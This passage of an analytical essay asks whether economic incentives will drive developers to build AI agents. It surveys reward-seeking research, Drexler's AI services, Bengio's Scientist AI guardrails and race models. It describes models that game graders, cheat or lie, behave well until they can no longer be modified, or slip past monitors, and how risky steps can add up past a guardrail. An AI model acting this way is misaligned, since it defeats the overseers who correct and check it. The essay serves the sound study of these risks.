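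This is much better evidence for unordered drives than a list of anecdotes, because the researchers changed one belief and measured the effect. The tendency grew while OpenAI was training the model to be more capable, which is roughly what we would expect if Soares's argument is right. But the copies of o3 were not the finished product, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. They chose programming partly because they expected the effect to be strongest there.

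*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project done during a training course, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer has published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. It did not find the effect. One negative result on a different model doesn't refute the findings about o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking. The amount and kind of training may matter a great deal.

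### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training can spread a trait that the grader never rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average level = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward,

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if behaviour with the trait tends to earn more reward. Suppose half of a model's answers show some trait and earn 0.8 on average, while the rest earn 0.4. The covariance is 0.1 and the average reward is 0.6, so the trait's share rises by about 0.17. If each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward, two thirds of the answers will show the trait after one round. The grader may have no rule about the trait at all.

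The researchers confirmed the pattern in a small artificial system in which an action's reward depended only on its hidden quality. Traits spread if they were associated with high quality and declined if they were associated with poor quality. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, even if it would have been useful. The researchers also tested the equation on small language models.

On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper presents it as a shared basis for testing arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, enough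 variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

Suppose a developer can run 1,000 rounds of training. If it uses 10 kinds of task, each gets 100 rounds, which may be enough for the model to learn a separate habit for each. If it uses 1,000 kinds, each gets one round, which is too little for the model to learn separate habits. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every kind of task, so all 1,000 rounds can reinforce it in either case.

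This offers a new way to support the last step of the economic argument. Customers want agents that can handle many kinds of work, so developers have a reason to train them on many kinds of task. If the hypothesis is right, that variety also encourages a motive that neither customers nor developers wanted. A company could meet the demand for versatility while sincerely trying to build a modest and predictable product.

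Variety in training favours general strategies over narrow habits, but it doesn't by itself decide between seeking reward and trying to do what the developer intends, which also works everywhere if the grader rewards it. Training favours reward-seeking where the grader makes mistakes, because a model that follows the developer's intention scores lower there than one that follows the grader. Better graders would help, as would training that gives models less reason to distinguish approval from good work. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it "far from certain" that models with motives of this kind will arise, partly because developers have such techniques.

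An AI can also seek reward without having a long-term goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how reinforcement learning could strengthen a pattern that makes an AI grab trash when trash is nearby, and notes that such motivations don't imply coherent long-term aims. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current systems as still somewhat incoherent, though increasingly directed at scoring well. Like Shah's day-long planner, a model that seeks a good score only on its present task might cheat or lie today but has no reason to prepare for next year. A model might instead seek good scores so that its developers won't modify it, which would give it a reason to behave well until they could no longer modify it. Højmark and colleagues' method does not distinguish these two models, because both change their behaviour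 when they learn that the grader rewards something else.

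## AI services and Scientist AI as alternatives to agents

If training can give agents motives that nobody ordered, developers have a reason to look for systems that do the same work without being agents. Eric Drexler and Yoshua Bengio have made the two most developed proposals. To defeat the economic argument on its own terms, an alternative has to leave the developer at least as well off as an agent would:

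value of alternative − its cost ≥ value of agent − its cost.

Suppose an agent does work worth $100 a day and costs $30 to run, supervise and insure. An alternative whose work is worth only $90 is still the better deal if it costs less than $20. So an alternative can compete by matching the agent's usefulness, or by being cheap enough to make up for being less useful. If it does neither, somebody has to stop developers from building agents. The alternative also has to be the better deal almost everywhere, because the economic argument requires only that some capable developers build powerful agents. The argument could still hold if an alternative won 95% of the market.

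### General ability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from how people produce AI and what they use it for. He objects to the habit of picturing superintelligence as a single mind with goals. Developers build systems that perform tasks, such as translating a text or designing a part, and Drexler calls these services. He calls his model comprehensive AI services because the stock of services could grow to cover every task that people want done.

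A collection of AI services could grow to cover any task because developing a new service is also a task. Suppose a hospital wants software that finds a rare disease in scans. One service collects and cleans the data, another chooses a design, another trains the system and another looks for cases where it fails. The finished product only reads scans, so the process runs again when the hospital wants something different. Drexler counts this ability to produce any service on request as general intelligence, though no single system in the process has to be general or pursue anything beyond its own task. The process can also produce agents.

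The AI services model also changes the usual account of runaway improvement, in which an agent rewrites itself to become more intelligent and so gets better at rewriting itself. AI research consists of tasks, and automating them speeds up the development of all AI systems without any system modifying itself. Fast self-improvement seemed to require an agent, but if a laboratory can get the same progress from a set of research services, it has one less reason to build one.

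The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, compared the idea to physical technology. A human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines because, unlike evolution, they did not have to fit every ability into one body. Alexander therefore saw no reason why engineers would build one AI that both translates languages and plays Go.

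### Why bounded systems might be enough

Drexler's central economic claim is that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value over services. Customers pay for work, and some combination of services could do any work that a general agent does. Services can also be knowledgeable and still stay bounded. Knowledge of medicine helps a translation service with medical reports, and knowledge of how people think helps it with jokes, but it still only produces translations.

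He also argues that strong optimisation can make a system safer by narrowing what it does. Computing costs money, and a translator that spent some of its computing on plans for its own survival would cost more than one that didn't. The argument holds if the developer's objective penalises the system for the resources it uses and for its effects outside the task. Developers pay for their own computing but often don't pay for harm to other people. The pressure to cut costs should therefore remove scheming that only wastes computing, but it might leave scheming that brings in revenue.

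Someone has to decide which AI services to use, in what order, and what to do when one fails. Customers would pay for an agent that makes these decisions without a person, so the argument that agents add nothing is incomplete. Drexler does expect broad systems to coordinate narrower ones, so the disagreement is about how much of the coordination people can keep doing without losing to competitors who automate it.

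Drexler's answer distinguishes three ways people can be involved: participation, guidance and monitoring. If a laboratory's AI services tested 1,000 training methods a day and a researcher had to approve every test, work could go only as fast as the approvals. But people can choose which abilities the laboratory should pursue, and monitor its spending and safety tests, without holding up the experiments. Human oversight therefore need not slow basic research much, even when the research is extremely fast. Drexler treats applications that act on the outside world as a different case with its own risks.

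He also thinks that competition gives organisations little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. A trading program has to act in a fraction of a second, but a board deciding whether to build a factory can take a week to read the advice of several AI systems. If the factory takes two years to build, that week adds about 1% to the project's length. This is a good reply to the argument that people are too slow, at least for decisions that are rare and large. It gets weaker as the rest of the project speeds up. If better design and construction cut the building time to ten weeks, the same week adds 10%, and a board that accepts every recommendation only adds delay.

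### A chief executive in four parts

Carlsmith's 2021 report describes how a company might use AI services to do its chief executive's planning. The work could be split among four systems, none of which has to be a planner itself: one predicts the results of a plan, one generates plans, one checks whether they are legal, and one divides the chosen plan into tasks.

To see what they do together, suppose the generator writes 1,000 plans. The legal checker rejects 300, and the predictor estimates next year's profit under each of the other 700. A few lines of ordinary code pick the plan with the highest estimate, and the task divider sends jobs to other services, which carry them out. If *G* is the set of generated plans and *L* the set of legal ones, then

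chosen plan = the *a* in both *G* and *L* for which predicted profit is highest.

This is nearly the same calculation that Karnofsky gave for both tools and agents, plus a filter for legality. Other services then execute the plan, so the company has the agent version.

No part of the arrangement pursues profit. The predictor gains nothing from a high estimate, and the generator writes bad plans as well as good ones. But if a supplier goes bankrupt, the estimates change and the arrangement switches to another route to profit. The arrangement as a whole is goal-directed because it selects its behaviour based on predicted outcomes. Carlsmith reached the same conclusion.

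The danger of the combined system depends heavily on how many plans it considers. Suppose that one generated plan in 10,000 would bring very high profits by doing something harmful that the legal checker misses. The chance of generating at least one such plan is 0.1% with 10 plans, about 10% with 1,000, and above 99.99% with 100,000. Such a plan is also likely to be chosen if it is generated, because it scores so well. A company that wants better plans has a reason to generate more of them.

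Dividing the work still has advantages. A plan to prevent the board from switching the system off would have to pass between the parts as text, where a person or another program could find it, whereas in a single trained network it might be impossible to locate. The company can also replace the legal checker without changing the rest, or put a person between the predictor and the task divider.

These advantages depend on training the parts separately. If the company trained all four together on the profits they produced, it would reward the predictor for estimates that led to profitable choices, whether or not the estimates were accurate. The generator might learn wordings that the legal checker tends to pass. Joint training would probably raise profits in the short run, so competition discourages the separate training that makes the arrangement easy to inspect. Drexler listed the conditions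 for avoiding agent-like behaviour in systems of services as a subject for further study.

Dividing the work might also make the results worse. Richard Ngo objected in 2019 that many complex tasks are hard to break into separate subtasks. For example, the profit from a plan depends on how well the company carries it out, which the predictor can't judge until the task divider has finished. If each of the four parts produces usable output 95% of the time, and nobody corrects the failures, the whole system succeeds only 81% of the time. A single system that handles the entire problem avoids these failures between parts, though it may have other weaknesses that are harder to find.

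### Efficiency for free

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a more general version of the objection with Shah in 2019. Shah had called for alternatives to goal-directed agents, and Dai replied that such agents are efficient automatically, while an alternative has to achieve both efficiency and safety. Training a system to reach a goal produces whatever methods work, including ones nobody thought of, while someone designing a system of services has to work out how to divide each job. Competitive pressure might also eventually turn the alternative into something very like an agent.

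Shah called this a significant point but answered that an agent with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn an extra $20 billion by using agents instead of services. If it thinks the agents have a 3% chance of destroying it, the expected loss is $30 billion and it should choose services. At a 1% chance, the expected loss falls to $10 billion and it should choose agents. Developers who take the danger seriously may therefore choose alternatives that are less profitable than agents.

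Shah acknowledged that developers might underestimate the danger, or build agents anyway because they were racing one another, but hoped that researchers could convince all the relevant actors. Convincing all of them would be hard, because developers whose estimates differ only a little, as in this example, will make opposite choices, and the least worried will go ahead.

Dai also suggested that goal-directed agents could avoid some problems of relying on people, who make mistakes and can be corrupted. Shah pointed out that an agent's goal has to come from people too. By the end of the exchange, Dai claimed only that the two approaches looked about equally unpromising. Shah was more hopeful about the alternatives, partly out of general optimism about AI safety.

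### How the services model has aged

Alexander found most of Drexler's picture sensible but had three doubts. The first was about tasks with few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, which people handle with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler agreed that such work might need new kinds of AI with broad models of the world, but did not think they had to be agents. Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services, since training in simulated worlds resembles the process that produced humans. Finally, he asked whether Gwern was right that systems that choose what to look at and read would eventually outperform systems that don't.

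Alexander expected agents mainly because he thought their greater capabilities would create pressure to build them. A system built with the methods of 2019 might study past attempts to make paperclips and give a person plans that worked 10% better, while the agents that people feared would do far more. Alexander reported that Drexler disagreed and that he did not understand Drexler's reasons.

Drexler expects dangerous agents to arrive, if they do, in a world that already has superintelligent services. An agent would then add little value, because services would already cover most of what it could do. People would also have very capable help in detecting and containing it. Before that point, however, services will have gaps, and an agent that can fill one is worth a lot. The argument that agents add little value therefore applies better to the distant future than to the years when companies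 decide what to build first.

In 2023, Drexler reassessed his report in light of large language models. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, and he wrote that language models weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. He still thought most of his account fitted what had happened, since people were using general models for particular tasks.

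His model had always allowed for dangerous superintelligent agents, and he wrote that they might appear "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". Language models suggested to him that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and he considered their development likely even though AI services had made them less valuable. A language model with no goals of its own could still be prompted to act like an agent that had them. He expected harm to come mostly from people who were careless, malicious or hungry for power.

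Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable than equally capable systems made of task-focused parts, and he listed inertia, anthropomorphism and bragging rights as bad reasons to build them. He therefore accepts most of the economic argument's conclusion, that developers will build agents, but rejects its explanation, that agents are worth more. This disagreement matters little for predicting whether agents will exist, because an agent built for prestige still exists.

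Drexler also predicted that the services people use directly would come to act as "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents". He calls the underlying structure an open agency, in which some systems propose plans, others compete to find flaws in them, and people can inspect what the systems send each other. Such a service counts as an agent here because it chooses and carries out actions. The proposal has therefore become a way to build agents from separate parts, which could make them much safer without reducing how many are built.

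Drexler's model would need evidence to refute the economic argument outright, showing that services and human decision-makers can match a general agent on long, unpredictable jobs, even after including the cost of dividing the work and combining the results. The strongest point in its favour once seemed to be that specialised systems were cheaper to build than general ones. Now that one AI system can do many kinds of work, a developer may find it cheaper to let that system run the whole job. Advanced services might still help people detect and stop rogue agents, but this would limit the harm from agents without removing the reason to build them.

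### A predictor without goals

In the discussion of Shah's post, one reader proposed a different alternative, a system that searches its model of the world for an answer and never considers what effect the answer will have. It could not manipulate anyone, because manipulation requires predicting how people will respond. The reader did not know how to build such a system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research plan for a related system called Scientist AI. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI.

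Scientist AI would have two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, each describing causes and effects, and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by combining the theories. For a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, it estimates

P(*Y* | *X*) = Σ P(*T* | data) × P(*Y* | *X*, *T*),

where the sum runs over the theories *T*. Suppose the data give a 70% probability to a theory on which a drug helps 90% of patients, and 30% to a theory on which it helps 20%. The probability that the drug will help the next patient is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The system doesn't simply adopt the likelier theory and answer 90%, which protects its users from overconfidence when the less likely theory involves something terrible.

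Bengio and colleagues think that dangerous agency depends on intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome to another). A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has almost no affordances. A chess program prefers winning, but a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities doesn't prefer any answer to any other. The classifier would have a preference if its developer counted errors about one category twice as heavily as errors about another. Scientist AI is supposed to be intelligent but have no goals and only one affordance, reporting the probability that best fits the data.

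Scientist AI also differs from a language model in how it treats text. If thousands of web pages say that a supplement cures colds, a model trained to continue text learns to repeat the claim. Scientist AI would record only that people wrote the claim, and would treat its truth as one possible reason they did, alongside advertising and honest error. Bengio and colleagues hope that explaining what people say, instead of imitating them, will keep the system from picking up human drives such as self-preservation.

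A system that only makes predictions might still influence the world. If it announces a 90% chance that a bank will fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money, making the forecast come true. If it announces 5%, they may stay calm, which would also make the forecast come true. Either answer is accurate once given, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the system gives. The 2025 plan's remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. That removes the ambiguity, though a bank regulator may care more about what will happen once the forecast is public.

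### What Scientist AI offers a developer

Bengio and colleagues see scientific research as the main direct use of Scientist AI. The system would keep track of competing theories and suggest the experiments most likely to tell them apart. People would run the experiments and add the results to the next round of data. A drug company might pay a great deal for this, especially if the system's answers included its reasoning and a confidence estimate. Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to become more accurate and safer with more computing power, so a developer would not have to trade capability against safety.

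These advantages help a customer who wants to know something, but one who wants something done still needs a person or program to do it. The 2025 paper recognises the appeal of agents. It cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth 10 quadrillion dollars, and argues that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous AI. It doesn't claim that Scientist AI will win this competition unaided, but expresses the hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if people can get many of the benefits safely. For example, if agents were worth 100 to a country and the best alternative 20, the country would lose 80 by giving up agents. An alternative worth 70 would reduce that loss to 30, which might be low enough for an agreement.

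The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that Scientist AI would fall behind even in science, because the best way to do science is to seek out information actively, and laboratories that let their AI do so would always be ahead. The post adds that a system can't learn what causes what by watching alone. If people who carry umbrellas also have wet shoes, the umbrellas might cause the wet shoes or rain might cause both, and the surest way to find out is to hand out umbrellas on randomly chosen days.

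The claim about causes is too strong. A reader replied that some assumptions about causes are easy to obtain, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. More importantly, as with the melting-point tests, the system that learns from an experiment need not be the one that performs it. The record of a randomised drug trial contains the same information about causes whether a person or an AI ran the trial. The objection holds only for speed. Waiting for people to perform each experiment slows a laboratory's learning if the experiments take seconds, as many do in computer science, but hardly slows it if they take months.

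In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues respond to the objection that rivals would outcompete a non-agentic system. They distinguish the predictor, which must have no goals, from the rest of the system, which may act. Ordinary code around the predictor, called the scaffold, can search databases, run simulations and gather information under rules that people can audit. The predictor can also learn from records of what happened when earlier systems used such tools.

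This answers the complaint that Scientist AI would be passive, but developers who adopt the design still face a disadvantage. They can't train the predictor on the results of its own actions, so they give up a kind of reinforcement learning that competitors will keep using. A learned component may choose which tools to use, but its success has to be measured by better predictions, not by effects in the outside world. Experiments would have to show whether better predictions can make up for the lost training, and the 2026 paper leaves the design of such an agent to future work.

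### When a loop turns the predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding the results of each action into the next question, in a loop like Tallinn's. The forum critic adds that an agent could result without anyone intending it because, as Armstrong argued about tools, the system's plan for curing cancer might include building one.

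The 2025 Scientist AI plan offers several protections. The system starts each query with no memory of the last one, so it can't by itself pursue a goal from one query to the next. A second copy can check whether an answer would be dangerous to release. But a user can run the system in a loop that supplies the memory, and a user who controls the software can remove the second copy. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures can't solve this problem without laws and treaties.

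By 2026 they had moved from trying to prevent the loop to trying to make it safe. They write that their guarantees don't rule out using the predictor inside an agent, but that any agency should come from the scaffold, where the goal is written down. As with the chief executive in four parts, the whole can be an agent although the predictor inside it is not. This improves on an ordinary agent because nobody has to guess the goal from a trained network's behaviour. A written goal can still be a bad one, and the 2025 paper warns that the usual dangerous subgoals could reappear when someone asks the system for plans. For example, if gaining control of a supplier is the best way to reach a target, an honest predictor's answer will include it.

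Most of the 2026 paper concerns the remaining worry that training might produce a predictor with hidden aims. The argument begins with predictors that fit the training objective about equally well. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and *C* the most that training can multiply that share. Then

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a serious, deliberate harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor supervises a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor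 for the effects of its answers.

The inequality follows easily from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. The chatbot figure assumes that errors are independent, which the theorem doesn't require and which is often false of neural networks. A network that misclassified flattery as harmless might make all 10,000 errors for that one reason, and the chance of making them all would then be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say that neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly in practice, and that the sparsity they rely on could disappear if harmful errors coincided with patterns that remain common after training. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores, since finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small.

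The design partly answers Soares. A developer who never trains the predictor on success in the world removes the pressure that he expects to make systems driven, but the proof doesn't yet show that the predictor can't become driven in some other way.

### A guardrail on other people's agents

Scientist AI would require the least change from the market if it were used as a guardrail, a system that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. In the 2025 plan, Scientist AI first considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule. It then estimates the probability that the action would break the rule under at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

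The 2026 paper makes the test exact for a predictor that checks its own answers, and extends the idea to actions. Let *H* be a harmful event. The guardrail compares the log-odds of *H* if the system goes ahead with the log-odds if it holds back, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It blocks the step if

log-odds of *H* if released − log-odds of *H* if withheld ≥ *α*,

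for some limit *α* that people have chosen. A step that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the log-odds by about 0.69, so a limit of 0.1 would block it.

Small increases can add up, however. If each of 100 steps raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05, the guardrail would allow every one, but together they would raise the log-odds by 5 and the chance of harm from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the risk of the whole sequence as a separate condition that developers must check, and suggest giving a system a fixed limit on the total risk it can add across its steps.

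For a company that sells agents, an automated guardrail could be much more attractive than a human reviewer. It could check each step in seconds, so under Amdahl's law checking would limit the overall speedup far less, and it could lower the cost *c* that determines whether a check is worthwhile. But Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, or the agent may find ways around it. If checking a step takes as much computing as choosing it, the guardrail doubles the computing bill. False alarms also cost money, since a guardrail that wrongly stops 1% of steps would interrupt a 200-step job twice on average.

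LawZero, the organisation that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, is concentrating on this use first. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it started in Montreal in June 2025 with 40 million dollars from philanthropic backers. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars, which is a large sum for safety research but a very small fraction of what the leading companies spend on agents.

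LawZero first aims to build a tool that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, which names the Canadian developer Cohere as a possible partner. Its more distant hope is a new model that could replace ChatGPT or Claude. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Bengio likewise presented Scientist AI as a possible monitor for agents that people don't trust. He named the commercial value of automating human work as one of the forces behind those agents.

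LawZero's published research so far is mostly groundwork. The July 2026 paper sets requirements for the predictor but gives no finished method for the essential step of turning raw text into records of who claimed what. LawZero also lists a non-technical overview of Scientist AI and a study of whether existing language models can detect noise added to their internal calculations, an ability that might let a model detect that it is in training. Another paper from September, *AI Safety* (2026), places the predictor in a larger system. For example, an agent might propose installing a software patch and the predictor would forecast the consequences, with independent checks and operational controls around both.

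To replace agents, Scientist AI would have to be as useful as the agents it competes with, or cheap enough to make up for being less useful, even though its predictor is trained without rewards for action. No experiment has yet shown that the predictor and its scaffold can do either. Where they fall short, Scientist AI would need rules that also bind competitors. Its use as a guardrail is compatible with the economic argument, since it assumes that companies will build agents and tries to make them less dangerous, but companies must still find the guardrail worth buying. A company gains from blocking actions that would cost it money, but it also chooses the limit *α*, and a competitor that sets a looser limit will finish more jobs.

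## Whether strong incentives are enough for agents to be built

Developers are under pressure to build agents both from competitors with looser safety limits and from customers willing to pay for agents. The pressure from customers would exist even without competitors. The economic argument usually combines the two: developers gain by building agents or lose by holding back, so some will build them. Some writers treat this conclusion as certain. The Cosmos Institute quotes, and disputes, an essay claiming that agents able to replace human workers "will inevitably be created" because tools can't match their usefulness. On that view, people can only choose between hurrying to build such agents and waiting for someone else to do it.

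The inference is attractive partly because only one developer has to build agents for it to hold. If ten companies could build powerful agents, and each independently had a 20% chance of deciding to, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But companies don't decide independently. A law, a shared fear or a frightening accident can change all ten decisions at once, so it matters why developers build agents and whether anything could stop all of them at the same time.

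### When building agents is a prisoner's dilemma

A small invented game separates the two pressures. Two developers each decide whether to sell agents or only tools. Three quantities determine what they get:

- *g* is what a developer gains from customers by selling agents, after its own costs.
- *s* is the business that a developer selling agents takes from a rival that sells only tools.
- *d* is the expected damage that one developer's agents do to each of the two companies, for example through an accident that turns the public against the whole industry.

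Suppose *g* is 6, *s* is 4 and *d* is 8. The table shows what one developer gets, compared with what it would get if both held back.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −*s* − *d* = −12 |
| Developer builds agents | *g* + *s* − *d* = 2 | *g* − 2*d* = −10 |

If the rival holds back, building brings 2 instead of 0. If the rival builds, it brings −10 instead of −12. Each developer therefore does better by building whatever the other does, yet both end up at −10 when they could have had 0. A game with this pattern is a prisoner's dilemma. In general, building pays whatever the rival does if *g* + *s* > *d*, and both developers regret the result if *g* < 2*d*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

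*g*/2 < *d* < *g* + *s*,

which here means when the damage is between 3 and 10.

With damage of 8, developers build agents only because of pressure from rivals. If *s* were zero, a developer that built agents would gain 6 from customers and lose 8, so neither would build them. With damage of only 2, customers' money is enough to make both developers build. Each gets 2, and neither has reason to want an agreement to stop. With damage above 10, neither builds, even though customers would pay and a rival could lose business. Strong incentives in the ordinary sense, meaning a large *g*, are therefore not quite enough to show that developers will build agents, because the damage they expect to suffer themselves has to be smaller than *g* + *s*.

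The game changes if the damage can happen only once. Suppose one developer's agents could cause a catastrophe that ruins both companies, and a second developer's agents would add nothing to the danger. If *d* is 12, a developer gets −2 by building alone, −16 by holding back alone, and −6 if both build. Each developer now does best by copying the other. Economists call this an assurance game. The two developers could both hold back without needing a penalty for cheating, as long as each could check that the other was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, checking isn't enough because each would still gain by breaking the agreement.

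### Racing with fewer precautions

Developers can also build agents but put too little effort into making them safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the *s* in the game above). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

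A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that gives up a sliver of safety, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

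(*s* × *e*)/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With five bitter rivals and a *μ* of 2, each team takes two fifths of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 60%. With two such rivals, each takes every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table applies their formulas with *μ* at 2.

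| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity raises the risk, and more teams usually do too. The risk is lowest when the teams know least about their own and each other's capability, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so with an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 results in a safety level of 0.3. A larger *μ* lowers the risk in every case, because cutting corners then matters less relative to skill.

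Every team in this model enters the race, so the model can't show that anyone will build agents. It is more useful for the last step of the economic argument, because it gives a reason why developers who do build agents might release more dangerous ones than they would without competitors. It probably exaggerates the danger for ordinary commercial agents, because it has a single winner and a single launch. A company that sells agents every month can lose customers to a more careful rival after a bad accident, so it has some commercial reason to make its agents safe.

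### Developers who want to race

Someone in a prisoner's dilemma would be glad to stop if everyone else did. Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI in 2012 and joined Anthropic in 2025, doubts that this describes most AI developers. In July 2025 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that too many of them don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or perhaps don't care about them. He expected Anthropic's competitors to be delighted if it left the race, since they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier. He thought progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies.

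The two-developer game can represent his view by giving the developers different beliefs. Suppose one thinks the damage is 8 and the other thinks it is 2. The unworried developer builds whatever its rival does. It expects to get 2 if both build and 8 if its rival drops out, so it would indeed be delighted. The worried developer then builds too, because it expects −10 if it builds and −12 if it doesn't. Only the worried developer would sign an agreement to stop, though an outsider who saw the two companies racing might suppose that both felt trapped. A government could still stop the worried developer with a fine of just over 2, and both developers with a fine of more than 8.

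If Karnofsky is right, the inference from incentives to agents is stronger, because some developers would build agents even without pressure from rivals. His view also makes it easier to justify staying in the race, as his employer, Anthropic, does. He acknowledges that he is not neutral, since he works there and is married to its president. He also sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy, and says that high assurance would require everyone to follow the same rules.

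In the meantime he favours pressing companies to adopt cheap safety measures, as campaigners did when they persuaded food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. That approach suits measures that don't make a company fall behind its competitors, but it is unlikely to persuade a company to give up agents, because the company would lose a large market.

### Competition over the long run

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has a more general theory of why societies find it hard to refuse a useful technology. Scholars have long argued about whether technology shapes history or people shape technology. Those who study particular decisions tend to find people with competing ideas, and don't think a technology such as the bicycle had to turn out the way it did. Those who study centuries find regular trends that no one seems to have chosen. Dafoe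 thinks both groups can be right at the scale they study.

Dafoe attributes the long trends to military and economic competition. Critics of technological determinism have long argued that technology only opens a door. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe replied that competition "forces us through" it. Any group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if another group uses it to gain an advantage, the first must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the second.

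His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. Japan had firearms at the start of their rule, but the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. This lasted for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. About 15 years of upheaval followed, after which a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

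The example supports the claim that competition eventually wins, but it also shows that this can take a long time. Wiblin pointed out to Dafoe that the sea protected Japan. An AI company has much less protection, because a rival's better product can reach its customers the same day. Still, a delay far shorter than 200 years might be valuable if researchers used the time to make agents safer. Dafoe chose the case for its clarity and says that most are less clear-cut, so it is more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for judging its strength.

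The theory also doesn't imply that the winning technology is good for the people who adopt it. Dafoe gives the example of the agricultural revolution, which probably worsened the typical person's health for a long time. Competition could favour agents that raise a company's profits this year even if they endanger everyone ten years later.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

How strongly competition favours agents depends on the size of their advantage. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated it for a whole economy between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never works independently. In Agent World, agents can replace workers and researchers, and firms get more agents by buying more computing power. Output is

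- in Tool World: *Y* = *K*^*α* × (*A* × *L*)^(1 − *α*)
- in Agent World: *Y* = *K*^*α* × (*A* × (*L* + *ωN*))^(1 − *α*)

where *K* is physical capital, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of human workers and *N* the number of agents. One agent does the work of *ω* people, and *α*, capital's share of output, is 0.35. Research works in a similar way. A tool makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive, while agents join the research workforce as extra researchers.

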